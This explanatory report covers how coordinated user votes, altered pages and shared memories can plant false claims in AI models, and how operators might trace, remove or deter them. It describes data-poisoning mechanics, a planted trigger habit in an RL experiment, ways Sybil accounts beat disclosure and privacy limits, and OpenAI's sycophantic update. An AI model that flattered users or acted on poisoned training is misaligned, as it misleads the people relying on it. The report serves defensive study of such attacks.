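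After the filtering, the model could still state more than half of the known facts. The model may have inferred them from related text or guessed a common answer, and the filter may have missed some unusual names. Similarly, a model could keep saying that Harbour Clinic takes no walk-ins after the operator has removed every vote on that sentence, perhaps because it has learned that most clinics nearby require appointments.

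For facts that only the full model knew, at best 35% of the ten highest-scoring sentences in Common Corpus named both parts of the fact, and at best 26% did in Wikipedia. For one method on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences named only one part, such as Paris without France. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23."

Such sentences may have helped the model, so they are not necessarily errors. The same methods did better on some grammatical patterns, where up to 86% of the top sentences contained the pattern. But an operator who treated the top-scoring items as the source of a belief could accuse people who had only mentioned Harbour Clinic. The models in this study were small and the researchers trained each one only once, so the rates for a large commercial model could differ.

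### If fifty accounts taught the same claim

Leave-one-out effects can be tiny when many people teach a model the same thing. Suppose fifty accounts each upvoted the false claim about Harbour Clinic. With invented numbers, let the log odds of the false answer start at −3 and rise by 0.2 with each vote:

| Votes removed before retraining | Log odds of the false answer | Probability of the false answer |
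|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 6.8 | 99.9% |
| 25 | 2 | 88.1% |
| 40 | −1 | 26.9% |
| 50 | −3 | 4.7% |

Removing any one of the fifty votes lowers the probability by about 0.02 percentage points. These effects add up to about one point, but removing all fifty votes together lowers the probability by 95 points. Each account holder could truthfully say that the model would have given the same answer without her vote.

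The operator therefore needs the effect of removing a whole group. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, estimate it by adding a term for how pairs of examples act together:

group effect ≈ sum of single effects + ½ × sum of pair interactions

The pair term is large when two examples push the model in the same direction. For a group of *k* similar examples, the sum of single effects grows in proportion to *k*, and the sum of pair terms grows in proportion to *k*². With image classifiers and other small models, estimates that included the pair terms matched the results of retraining much better than estimates that only added up single effects.

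In the Harbour Clinic example, removing all fifty votes raises the loss on the false answer by 3.05. Adding up the single influence scores predicts a rise of 0.009, and including the pair term predicts 0.055. Both estimates are far too low because they extrapolate from the finished model, which gives the false answer such a high probability that small changes barely affect the loss.

Measuring the effect in log odds, as Yu and colleagues do, works better here, because each vote then scores 0.2 and the fifty scores add up to the correct total of 10. But the scores add up correctly only because the example assumes that every vote adds the same amount. If any ten votes were enough to teach the claim and the other forty added nothing, removing one vote would not change the log odds either. This is the *d* + *m* problem from the database notation, with fifty sources instead of two.

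The most direct solution is to retrain without the whole group. Lee and colleagues did this with categories of training text for their arithmetic model. The model solved none of 200 test problems when trained without worked examples, but 148 when the same amount of text was removed at random. The worked examples had the same format as the test, which probably increased their effect.

An operator would first have to decide which votes to group, because 10,000 votes contain far too many possible groups of 50 to test them all. Testing random combinations works for a few dozen retrieved passages, but it is impractical when each combination requires a training run. The operator could instead group votes that rewarded the same claim or came from accounts opened on the same day. Some attribution methods can score such groups directly. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional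 Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that nudges the finished model towards and away from an answer and measures how its loss on the training data changes. The method can add up these changes over groups of any size, such as all the feedback from one week.

A large group effect shows that the votes taught the claim, but, as with matching reports, not that the people behind them worked together.

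### From a vote to a changed answer

Most attribution research uses documents, but user feedback often reaches a model less directly. Many developers first train a reward model, which predicts which answers people prefer, and then use its scores to train the assistant. An investigator would have to trace the influence of a user's vote through both stages.

Influence functions have had some success with the first stage. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) took 15,000 comparisons between pairs of answers and reversed some of them to favour longer or more flattering answers. They then scored each comparison by whether it made the reward model worse on a separate set of trusted comparisons. This method found the reversed comparisons better than several others, including asking GPT-4o. When they applied it to the original data, human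 reviewers judged 47 of 100 flagged comparisons to be mislabelled.

That makes the method useful for choosing feedback to review but a poor basis for penalties, since 53 of the 100 flagged comparisons were not mislabelled. The method also depends on the trusted set. To find votes for the false claim about Harbour Clinic, the operator would need trusted comparisons in which the correct answer wins, so someone would already have to know the clinic's policy.

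The second stage usually involves reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, receives scores for them and becomes more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested attribution at this stage by planting a habit in a small model. The model received extra reward for including the made-up word "QZXBT" in some of its answers, so that it would learn to use the word whenever a prompt contained "frobnitz".

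In an earlier version of the experiment, Nautiyal removed the specially rewarded answers and retrained. The habit became 15 to 35 percentage points less frequent in three runs, while removing the same number of other answers had no effect. The rewarded answers had therefore strengthened the habit, but attribution methods could not reliably identify them. The methods found the training steps in which the model had changed, but so did a method that ignored the habit and measured only the size of each gradient. For individual answers, the results varied from run to run, and one reversed when Nautiyal had the same model write a new set of answers.

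Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to trace a vote's effects, because the model produces part of its own training data. *RL-IF* (2026) studies how one example can affect the data that a model collects later. In the clinic case, early false votes could make the claim appear in more answers, and honest users who can't check it might upvote those answers too. Removing the original fifty votes would then leave in place the honest votes they caused.

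### Keeping a ledger of training runs

Since attribution is unreliable for single votes, an operator would do better to record which feedback entered which training run. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger for documents. Before training, the developer publishes a hash of the dataset. After each step or at set checkpoints, the software adds an entry with:

- the step number
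- the identifiers of the documents used
- the model's test results
- a hash-like commitment to the new weights.

Each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

*h*ₜ = SHA-256(*h*ₜ₋₁, entryₜ)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If someone deletes a document identifier from entry 40, the hashes from that entry onwards no longer match. An auditor can recompute the chain and check that the first and last commitments match the models the developer claims to have started and finished with. The ledger does not prove that the developer carried out each training step correctly.

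For feedback, the ledger's entries would list ratings instead of documents, and each rating would need its own provenance record. The ledger can't show that a rating taught the model something, but it can rule some ratings out. If the model already made the false claim in June, a rating that first entered training in July did not teach the model that claim.

The operator can then narrow down the source of the claim:

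1. Ask each saved version of the model about walk-ins, in several phrasings, to find the first version that makes the claim.
2. Look up which feedback entered training between that version and the one before it.
3. Group that feedback by claim, account and time.
4. Starting from the earlier version, train one model with a suspect group and one without it.
5. As a control, train another model without a random group of the same size, and repeat all three runs with different random seeds.

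If the claim disappears only from the outputs of models trained without the suspect group, that group very probably taught it. This test requires a few training runs per group rather than one per vote.

The comparison should keep everything else in the update the same, because changes can interact. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check, an effect that testing one change alone could have missed.

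Developers may be able to afford such comparisons because they apply user feedback after a model's initial training. They can restart from a saved model and repeat only the later stage, which avoids the cost of training from scratch. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) puts that computing cost at up to hundreds of millions of dollars for a large model.

### Removing the belief

The quickest repair is a rollback, in which the operator returns to an earlier version of the model. OpenAI rolled back its sycophantic update this way. It first changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, then began the rollback the next day, which took about 24 hours. A rollback also undoes every improvement in the newer version, so few operators would use one to correct a single claim about a clinic. If the claim entered the model a year ago, the last version without it may be too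 old to use.

Retraining without the bad feedback is more precise. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the standard for exact unlearning, which requires the repaired model to be statistically indistinguishable from one never trained on the removed data. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) achieves exact deletion by replaying a logged training run without the deleted text. Its tests did not cover training across multiple graphics processors, which is how developers train large models.

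Retraining works only if the operator finds enough of the bad feedback. *Potion* (2024) points out that any poisoned examples left in the data can teach the model the same thing again. In the invented example above, an operator who found 25 of the 50 votes would still have a model that gave the false answer 88% of the time. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing unlearning methods also get worse rapidly when the operator has identified less than 80% of the bad data.

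Developers often filter out near-duplicates before training, so they might keep one of the fifty similar votes and exclude the other 49. *Exact Unlearning After Data Curation* (Jayraj, Sahoo and Mittla, 2026) shows that deleting a record can let in a similar one that the filter had excluded. If the operator deletes the vote that the filter kept and reruns the filter, another of the fifty could take its place. A ledger should therefore list the feedback that the filter excluded as well as the feedback it kept.

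Approximate unlearning avoids retraining by adjusting the finished model. A common method changes the weights to raise the loss on unwanted examples while keeping it low on others. It is hard to confirm that the model has forgotten a fact, because people can ask about it in many ways. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) recovered supposedly forgotten information from the scores a model gives to possible next words. A model that refuses to discuss Harbour Clinic may still contain the claim.

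How a model learned a fact also affects how well it can unlearn that fact. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, found that unlearning worked better when the model had learned a fact from several paraphrases, and was difficult when the fact was one of many in a longer text. A claim taught by fifty accounts in different words might therefore be easier to unlearn than one from a single long conversation, although these experiments did not involve users' votes.

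Removing the votes does not teach the model the clinic's real policy, so it may go back to guessing and could be wrong again. An operator who knows the correct answer could instead edit the model to replace the old claim, or give the assistant a reliable page to read. Developers can use differential privacy to limit in advance how much any one person's data affects a model, but this does not remove a claim the model has already learned.

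Xu, Du and colleagues add that document collections and saved memories can bring information back after a developer has removed it from the weights. If the altered directory page is still online, the assistant may find it and tell users again that Harbour Clinic takes no walk-ins. If some of them upvote the answer, training on their votes could teach the claim to the next version of the model.

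## Does disclosing sources deter coordinated manipulation?

Repairing a model does not stop the people who misled it from trying again. If assistants showed where their claims came from, manipulators might hold back for fear of exposure. Readers might also trust a claim less once they saw who had made it. Operators could use the disclosed details, or tips from people who had read them, to find and remove the accounts responsible.

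These three effects can occur separately. A label may worry the person it describes even if readers ignore it, and an operator can remove accounts using records it never publishes. The best evidence comes from the social network X, which in November 2025 began showing where each account operates from. Accounts whose location contradicted their profile then posted about 13% less, but other users responded to each of their posts about as much as before.

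### When manipulation still pays

A manipulator who weighs up costs and benefits will go ahead if

*p* × *G* > *C* + *q* × *L*.

Here *p* is the chance that the attempt works, *G* is the gain if it does, *C* is the cost of the attempt, *q* is the chance that it is exposed, and *L* is the loss if it is exposed. Disclosure raises *q*. It also lowers *p* if readers become more cautious or if the operator removes the false claim before many people see it.

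Suppose a fraudster opens accounts to spread the claim that patients at Harbour Clinic must pay a $20 deposit on a certain booking site. Each account makes one post, which costs $0.10 to write. The account itself costs $0.26, the average US price the Cambridge researchers found for a phone verification. One post in 20 brings in a deposit, so each post brings in $1 on average. If someone exposes the account, the fraudster buys another for $0.26.

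Suppose a real booking company posts the same claim under its own name, with the same costs and gains, except that each exposure also costs it $5 in other business. All these numbers are invented except the price of an account.

| Who posts the claim | Average profit per post with a 10% chance of exposure | Average profit per post with a 90% chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudster with disposable accounts | $0.61 | $0.41 |
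| Company under its own name | $0.14 | −$3.86 |

Disclosure deters the company but not the fraudster, who would still make $0.38 per post even if exposure were certain. With a 90% chance of exposure, the fraudster loses money only if fewer than 3% of posts bring in a deposit, down from 5% now. Disclosure would therefore have to stop about two in five of the people who now pay from doing so. New accounts are so cheap that fear of losing one has little effect. The outcome depends on whether readers become more careful and how quickly the operator acts.

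Some manipulators don't seek a profit. A government that spreads propaganda may accept a loss on every post, and it can deny any connection to an exposed account.

### What happened when X showed where accounts were

X launched its "About this account" feature on 22 November 2025. It shows how often an account has changed its username and the country or region where the account operates, which X infers from IP addresses (the network addresses the account connects from). If the account may be using a VPN, which hides a user's real network address, X warns that the location could be wrong.

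In *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) compared accounts before and after the launch of X's location feature. They started with 2.9 million users from older datasets, so they knew what location each account had claimed before the feature gave anyone a reason to change it. They kept the accounts that claimed to be in the United States and whose profiles showed an interest in US politics, then studied 4,100 that X placed outside the country and a random 4,100 that X placed inside it. They collected 1.3 million posts and 3.6 million replies, from seven weeks before the launch to fourteen weeks after.

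The two groups differed before the launch. The mismatched accounts were newer and had fewer followers. They posted more misleading content, and more about cryptocurrency and apparent scams, but their posts were less toxic. They did not lean further left or right than the other accounts.

Activity on X can change for many reasons, such as a busy week in politics, so the researchers used difference-in-differences, which measures how much more one group changed than the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both groups made 100 posts a week before the launch, and that afterwards the matched accounts made 90 and the mismatched accounts made 78.2. Without the feature, the mismatched accounts would presumably have made 90 too, so the estimated effect is a fall of 13.1% (78.2/90 − 1).

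This is the fall that Chuai and colleagues found. It grew during the first four weeks and then stayed roughly level, so it was not just a brief reaction to the news. It also varied greatly with where X placed the accounts:

| Location shown by X | Accounts | Change in activity |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 915 | −29.2% |
| Asia | 1,069 | −24.4% |
| Australia and Oceania | 139 | −6.6% (not significant) |
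| South America | 254 | −4.7% (not significant) |
| North America outside the US | 644 | −4.4% |
| Europe | 1,079 | −1.0% (not significant) |

Readers hardly reacted. The average number of reposts and replies per post fell by 1.2%, which could easily be due to chance. The margin of error runs from a fall of 6.7% to a rise of 4.6%, so the study could have missed a small effect. Total weekly reposts and replies to the mismatched accounts fell by 14.2%, but mainly because the accounts posted less.

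One likely reason is that X shows the location on the account's profile page, not beside each post. Many people repost or reply without opening the profile, but the account holder knows the location is there. Few users confronted the accounts about it, though replies that pointed out a mismatch rose from 0.1% to 0.7% of all replies to these accounts.

Chuai and colleagues suggest that account holders may have feared embarrassment or an investigation by X, or may have found that a false location no longer helped them make money. The figures give some support to the last explanation. Accounts that posted a lot about cryptocurrency cut their activity by 25.7%, compared with 13.0% for the others. For scam-related content, the figures were 20.7% and 15.4%. (Both figures in a pair can exceed 13.1% because these comparisons used a smaller set of 4,937 accounts.)

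Disclosure did not lead accounts that posted more misleading content to cut back significantly more than the rest (17.9% compared with 16.7%).

The evidence on removals is less clear. When the researchers checked, X had suspended 125 of the mismatched accounts and only 14 of the matched ones. X does not provide suspension dates, so some suspensions may have come before the launch. X could also have used its location data to find these accounts without making it public.

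### Relocation, deceit and coordination

A mismatch can have an honest explanation. The user may have moved abroad without updating their profile, share the account with colleagues in another country, or use a VPN for privacy. The 4,100 mismatched accounts also included 38 in Puerto Rico and three in the US Virgin Islands, which X lists separately from the US although both are US territories.

Chuai and colleagues argue that most of the drop in activity nevertheless came from deliberate deceit. An American is more likely to have moved to Canada or Europe than to Africa or Asia, and activity fell most in the places where relocation was least plausible. If people had simply disliked having their location shown, activity should have fallen more evenly.

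This is reasonable, but people in Nigeria or India may instead have posted less because they expected more abuse than people in Britain would when their location appeared, whether or not they meant to deceive anyone. Account holders were not asked in the study why they posted less.

The study also did not test whether any of the accounts were working together, so a campaign of 50 accounts would look the same in its results as 50 unconnected scammers. It followed only accounts that existed before the launch. If a group had abandoned its accounts and opened new ones that connected through US addresses, the researchers would have counted this as a fall in activity. They warn that the 13.1% figure does not apply to deceptive activity on X as a whole.

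The estimate also assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the feature. Their trends were fairly similar before the launch, apart from a slight downward drift in the mismatched group. An analysis that does not need this assumption gave a similar result, as did one that matched accounts by their characteristics. The feature therefore probably made these accounts less active, but it is much less certain that manipulation declined.

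### The wrong people held back on Weibo

Chinese platforms introduced location labels earlier and made them more prominent. On 28 April 2022, the social network Weibo began labeling posts and comments with the user's province, or with their country if they were abroad. Officials had presented such labels as a protection against misinformation and foreign interference.

Yang and Xu (2025), in *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions*, tracked comments on 165 government and media accounts. They saved copies every five minutes, so they captured many comments before censors deleted them. Disclosing locations did not deter users abroad, whose comments on posts about international affairs rose from an average of 0.41 per post to 0.78, then returned to the earlier level. Few of these users seem to have disguised their location, since 99.1% of the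 location tags stayed the same.

Users in China did hold back, especially on local issues in other provinces. On posts about a particular province, comments from people elsewhere in China fell from 6.10 per post to 0.42. The share of critical comments also fell, but insults about people's home regions increased sharply, nearly all of them between users in different provinces.

Yang and Xu conclude that people feared attacks from other users more than punishment by the state. If they had feared the state more, they should have been most careful when commenting on their own province, where officials could find them. But comments from inside the province also fell at first, from 1.85 to 0.15 per post. Local and outside comments both fell by more than 90%, so the argument depends mainly on local users soon returning while outsiders did not. The labels also reached everyone at once, so the study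 had no unaffected comparison group like the matched accounts on X.

Other studies support the finding about insults. Guo, Li and Yang (2023), in *Civilizing social media*, examined 162,887 Weibo comments on news about COVID-19. The odds that a comment contained an insult based on location rose by 33.5%, but such insults remained rare, going from about 0.35% of comments to 0.46%. Zhang and Xu (2025), in *The Effects of IP Address Revelation on Location-Based Name-Calling and User Engagement*, found that such insults also increased on Hupu, a Chinese discussion site similar to Reddit, and drove away users from certain regions.

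Location labels can also improve behaviour. Chuai and colleagues cite experiments on three Chinese platforms in which showing users' locations reduced cyberbullying, because people cared more about the impression they made.

Some criticism on Weibo moved elsewhere on the platform after IP disclosure became mandatory. *Location, Location, Reaction* (Li, Xu and Guo, 2026), which analyses more than 160,000 comments, found that negative comments became less common under government accounts but more common under other accounts, particularly in reposts. The University of Rhode Island's *Professor Xu examines the effects of mandatory IP disclosure on online criticism* describes this as a shift to less monitored spaces. The commenters were critics rather than manipulators, but manipulators could respond in the same way.

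The results from Weibo and X differ partly because X exposed contradictions in what accounts had said about themselves, while Weibo labelled everyone, including people who had never stated a location. Users abroad who had not hidden where they were had little to lose, but honest users commenting on another province suddenly became targets.

### Labels that readers missed

Disclosure can change readers' minds only if they notice it and understand what it means. Twitter (now X) used to tag some news outlets as state-affiliated media in small grey text under the account name. *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* reports a May 2022 test of these tags in which 2,555 people in the United States rated false tweets from state outlets on a scale from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate).

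| Label on the tweet | Average rating of false tweets |
|---|---|
| None | 1.92 |
| State-affiliated media | 1.96 |
| Fact-check warning | 1.73 |

The tags made no measurable difference, whether they named China, Serbia or no country, and they did not reduce trust in the outlet. Only 15% to 31% of participants, depending on the tag, correctly remembered the tag afterwards. Even fewer may have noticed it, since 11% of people who had seen no label also reported a state-media tag. The participants were otherwise paying attention, as 84% could pick out a tweet they had seen.

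The fact-check warning was larger and blue, and appeared directly below the tweet. About 52% of people remembered it. It also stated that the claim was false, whereas the state-media tag left readers to work out what the source implied. A third of participants said they had at least moderate trust in state-affiliated media, and the tag may have made false tweets more believable to those who trusted such media most.

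An earlier experiment used a much more prominent warning. In October 2020, *Source alerts can reduce the harms of foreign disinformation* tested 1,483 Americans with political posts based on real disinformation. Some posts had a conspicuous warning symbol and an alert that the account belonged to a foreign government, or specifically to the Russian government. The table shows how much each alert reduced the probability that people called the post truthful:

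| Participants | "Foreign government" alert | "Russian government" alert |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats who preferred Twitter | 26.4% | 23.2% |
| Republicans who preferred Twitter | 16.8% | 8.3% |
| Democrats who preferred Facebook | No significant effect | 18.6% |
| Republicans who preferred Facebook | No significant effect | No significant effect |

People saw a post designed for the platform they preferred, so the experiment can't show whether the platform or its users caused the difference between Twitter and Facebook. On Twitter, the alerts generally also made people say they were less likely to like or retweet the post, but they had no such effect on Facebook. These were stated intentions, and people may behave differently in a real feed.

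The alerts were more informative than a location or an owner's name because they showed that an account posing as an ordinary American belonged to a foreign government. To write such an alert, the platform must already know who controls the account. Provenance records lack that information for most coordinated campaigns.

Outside experiments, the evidence is mixed. *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* cites a study of Twitter data in which Chinese state media seemed to get fewer shares after the tags appeared. It also cites reports that views of and engagement with state media rose after Twitter dropped the tags in April 2023. Twitter made other changes in that period, so these trends are weaker evidence than an experiment. Still, the tags may have had a larger effect over months than in one short test.

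*Privacy cynicism and diminishing utility of state surveillance* (2024) analysed 24 million Weibo comments and found that location tags did not deter people from engaging with the tagged posts. *Combating Disinformation or Reinforcing Cognitive Bias* reported a controlled experiment in which a poster's location affected whether Weibo users thought the information was authentic, although whether the poster was from the reader's own area made no difference. Apparently, people can use a source label when a researcher shows it to them, but often ignore it while scrolling.

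### Paid editors on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's public edit history discloses far more about contributors' activity than most websites do, including what else each account has changed. Its terms also require people who edit for pay to say so.

Some paid editors hid their work anyway. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* reports that the public relations firm Portland Communications arranged edits for its clients. One former employee recalled, "The question was how we could keep doing it without getting caught." Wilmot writes in *To put it simply, it's hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia* that the firm hired middlemen and did not disclose this. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Bureau, reports that some of the edits were for Qatar, which had hired the firm in 2013.

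In the earlier formula, a public relations firm has a large *L* because exposure can damage its reputation and lose it clients, so disclosure should deter it. But the firm could reduce its chance of exposure by paying someone else to make the edits. Even after Wikipedia banned an account, the public history named the account but not the firm or its client.

The employee's remark suggests that the risk of exposure made the firm's work more expensive and more secretive, but the work continued. One case cannot show how often this happens. An investigation of people who broke the rule would also miss firms that obeyed it or turned down the work because of it.

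### From social media to assistants

These studies all concern posts and pages that people read directly, and none measured attempts to manipulate an AI system. Any conclusion about assistants therefore has to allow for several differences.

Disclosure can deter people only if they expect to be exposed. X announced its feature, and account holders could look at their own profiles. But the person behind "quayside77" is not notified when an assistant reads the altered directory page about Harbour Clinic, and she may not know that assistants use the directory. An operator that wanted to deter people like her would have to publicise its disclosures, perhaps through the websites where they post.

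A company that pays for generative engine optimisation may be paying mainly to appear in the source list. A link under an answer can bring customers to its page, so disclosure increases *G* as well as *q*. Disclosure would discourage such a company only if the list also revealed something unwelcome, such as that the company had paid for the article. The Kalamazoo Beacon, which presented itself as local news, lost nothing when ChatGPT named it as a source. A note that the site's owner is unknown would have been closer to what X did, because it would have cast doubt on the site's claim to be local news.

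Readers may also be less likely to notice a suspicious source in an assistant's answer than in a post on X. Each post on X has one author, while an assistant may combine ten pages into a single paragraph and put the list of sources behind a button. Suppose one of the ten pages was planted, 5% of readers open the list, and each of them looks at one source at random. Of 10,000 readers, 500 would open the list and about 50 would see the planted page. Even if all 50 stopped believing its claim, the disclosure would not affect the other 99.5% of readers.

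However, those 50 readers could still help the operator. If each has a 10% chance of recognising the page as false and reporting it, the chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%.

If only 1,000 people ask the question, about five see the page and the chance that anyone reports it falls to 41%. These figures are invented, but they show why a source list could help with detection even if it has almost no effect on the average reader. A single report may be enough to start an investigation, whereas the list has to reach most readers to persuade them. It helps least with obscure claims, which fewer people ask about and which attackers find easiest to plant.

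Software can also use a label that people overlook. An assistant that gives less weight to unknown accounts does so every time, without anyone opening a list. This lowers *p*, the quantity that matters against a fraudster with disposable accounts. But it shares a drawback with trust-weighted retrieval, which in tests removed true claims from untrusted sources along with false ones.

Disclosure is likely to deter some attackers more than others:

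| Attempt | What disclosure could reveal | Likely effect on the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A business hides a "remember us" instruction behind a "Summarize with AI" button | The business's own website | Strong, unless it can hire someone else to do it |
| A marketing network publishes articles for a client | An account or site name, but usually not the client | Weak, and a link may even be welcome |
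| A fraudster posts from disposable accounts | An account name | Very weak |
| A group upvotes a false answer | Nothing, unless the operator publishes information about votes | None, unless the group knows that the operator checks votes |

These ratings are inferences from the formula and the social media studies. The companies that Microsoft caught planting instructions were real businesses with reputations to protect. Voters differ because assistants do not normally tell users whose ratings shaped an answer. An operator could still announce that it logs votes by account and discards coordinated ones. This might discourage attackers without naming anyone, if they believed the checks worked.

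Attackers may also move between these routes, as critics on Weibo moved to less monitored spaces. If an assistant named the account behind every forum post, attackers could switch to submitting feedback, where nobody sees the contributors. A fall in suspicious forum posts would then look like success even if just as many false claims reached users.

An operator could test whether disclosure deters manipulation by introducing contributor labels in some regions several months before others. It would have to measure how many planted claims reached answers through any channel in each group of regions, because manipulators can open new accounts that a count of posts from known accounts would miss. It should also count honest corrections, since most of the people who stopped commenting on Weibo were not the ones the policy was meant to deter.

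## How can sources be disclosed without exposing the people behind them?

An operator can show different people different parts of the same provenance record. A user who reads a claim may only need to know that it came from one unconfirmed report, while security staff need to know which account submitted it. Several designs limit what each person sees, but they either hide signs of coordinated manipulation or still let someone identify honest contributors. Current rules in Europe and California require developers to describe their training data only in broad terms, and none expressly requires an operator to link a claim in an answer to the user who made it.

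### What a record reveals about an honest contributor

Network addresses, exact times and a contributor's other claims can expose a group of fake accounts, but they can also identify an honest person. The record of the saved memory about Harbour Clinic shows that user 2093 tried to get treatment there in March. If the clinic treats addiction, anyone who reads the record learns something about her health. A hospital employee who corrects a false claim about waiting times could lose her job if her manager sees who made the correction. Someone who disputes a government's account of a protest could be arrested.

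People have different reasons for looking at a record, so they need different parts of it:

| Who is looking | Purpose | What they could see |
|---|---|---|
| The contributor | To correct or withdraw her claim | Her message, the notes based on it and any training run that used her rating |
| Other users | To decide how far to trust the claim | The kind of source, the date and whether anyone has confirmed the claim |
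| The operator's security staff | To find accounts that work together | Account identifiers, times, network addresses and derivation links |
| An outside auditor | To check what the operator reports | Coded records, with names only if an investigation needs them |

The operator's own access is the hardest to limit, because the operator collects the data. Employees can leak records, and courts can demand them. Deleting network addresses after 90 days would reduce this danger, but it could also remove the evidence needed to trace an attack on feedback training, which might not be noticed until a new model repeats the attacker's claim months later.

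### Four ways to show less

Suppose the woman's report about Harbour Clinic goes into a memory that many users share, alongside the altered directory page. The operator could show its source to other users in several ways:

| Design | What another user would see | What it would hide |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | "User 2093 reported this at 08:41 on 9 March 2026" | Nothing in the fields shown |
| Pseudonym | "Contributor K7 reported this on 9 March 2026" | The account, but not K7's other reports |
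| Counts and broad categories | "One user report and one community directory, March 2026" | The account, the wording and the exact time |
| Minimum group of ten | "A community directory and fewer than ten user reports" | The exact number of reports as well |
| Sealed record | "One user report, identity sealed" | The identity, until an investigation opens the record |

Pseudonyms let readers see whether the same contributor has made other false claims. But if a contributor labelled K7 has also written about a school and an employer, someone who knows her may recognise her. A new pseudonym for each topic would prevent this, but it would also hide when the same accounts repeatedly act together.

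The operator also has to create pseudonyms that are hard to reverse. A plain hash of a ten-digit phone number offers little protection, because a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second could try all 10 billion possible numbers in ten seconds. Adding a key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

**Counts and broad categories** reveal less about each person. They can still affect behaviour. X showed only a country or region, yet accounts whose profiles contradicted it posted less. But changes in a count can identify someone. If the number of reports rises from one to two on the day a colleague complains about the clinic, her co-workers can guess who made the second report. An attacker with fifty accounts could also make a claim appear to have fifty supporters, unless the operator had already grouped the accounts.

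**Minimum group sizes** hide exact counts until enough people have made the same claim. An attacker can defeat this protection too, by submitting the claim from nine Sybil accounts and waiting for the display to change to "ten or more", which reveals that someone else has made it. A claim about an obscure clinic may also never reach ten reports, so readers could not tell whether it had one or nine.

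**Sealed records** keep the detail but restrict who can read it. When a report arrives, the software could encrypt the contributor's identity and split the key among the operator, an outside auditor and a users' representative, so that any two of them can open the record together. If 50 accounts made the claim, two keyholders could first open only the accounts' creation dates. If 49 of the accounts were created on the same morning, the keyholders could then open those 49 identities and leave user 2093's sealed.

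The operator would still need enough unsealed information to notice a problem, and it would have to keep identities out of its other logs. A government could also order two of the key holders to open a record, so a dissident may be safe only if the operator never stores her identity.

### Limiting each person's influence

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect a result, such as a trained model, so the operator has less need to know who each person is. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced the definition in 2006. A training procedure *M* that involves some randomness is differentially private, with privacy parameter ε, if

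Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

for every set of possible results *S* and every two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ only in one person's data. Here, *S* could be all the models that tell users Harbour Clinic takes no walk-ins. A smaller ε means a stricter limit.

To train a model this way, the software calculates a gradient for each person's data and shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit. It then sums the gradients and adds random noise. The vote in the earlier influence example had a gradient of (0.6, 0.2), with a length of about 0.63. With a limit of 0.32, the software would shrink it to about (0.3, 0.1). In practice, this method usually gives a slightly weaker guarantee, which adds a small term, δ, to the right-hand side of the formula.

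The limit for a group follows from changing the dataset one account at a time. Each change multiplies the probability by at most e<sup>ε</sup>, so *k* accounts can multiply it by at most e<sup>*k*ε</sup>. Suppose ε is 0.1 and, without an attack, training has a 0.5% chance of producing a model that makes the false claim:

| Accounts controlled by the attacker | Largest possible factor | Highest possible chance of the false claim |
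|---|---|---|
| 1 | e<sup>0.1</sup> ≈ 1.1 | 0.55% |
| 10 | e<sup>1</sup> ≈ 2.7 | 1.4% |
| 50 | e<sup>5</sup> ≈ 148 | 74% |

Fifty accounts might achieve far less than this, but the guarantee no longer rules out a successful attack. Differential privacy therefore protects much better against a lone manipulator than against a coordinated group. If the software applies the limit per account rather than per rating, one account that cast all 200 of the poisoned ratings in Hillel and colleagues' main attack could raise the probability by a factor of only about 1.1. If the attacker spread the ratings over 200 accounts, the factor could be as high as e<sup>20</sup>, or nearly 500 million, so the guarantee would offer no protection.

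The operator could limit the combined influence of fifty accounts to a factor of 1.1 by lowering ε to 0.002. This would require much more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate. It would also limit the influence of fifty honest patients who correctly report that the clinic has changed its policy.

Differential privacy also makes tracing harder. It limits how much removing any one account can change the model, and it adds noise that varies between training runs. An investigator who has only the model would therefore struggle to identify either an honest voter or a manipulator. The operator could still keep a log of votes, but anyone who obtained the log could identify the voters.

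Differential privacy also works poorly for small counts of sources. A standard way to protect a displayed count at ε = 0.1 adds noise with an average size of 10, so a single report about Harbour Clinic could easily appear as 12. Training a model with differential privacy also does not protect saved memories or retrieved pages, which the assistant can quote directly.

### Learning a source and erasing it under the GDPR

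The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over personal data, which is information about an identifiable living person. The claim that Harbour Clinic takes no walk-ins is about an organisation, so the clinic can't use these rights to find out who made it. But the record linking the claim to user 2093 is her personal data.

Suppose a patient tells a shared assistant that a named doctor at the clinic turns people away. Under the GDPR, the doctor can ask the operator for "any available information" about where it got this data. The law also requires organisations to disclose the source of data they got from someone else without being asked, with exceptions such as disproportionate effort. The operator may have little to tell her if it kept no record linking the claim to the patient. If it has such a record, it must weigh her request against the patient's privacy,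 and might say only that the claim came from another user.

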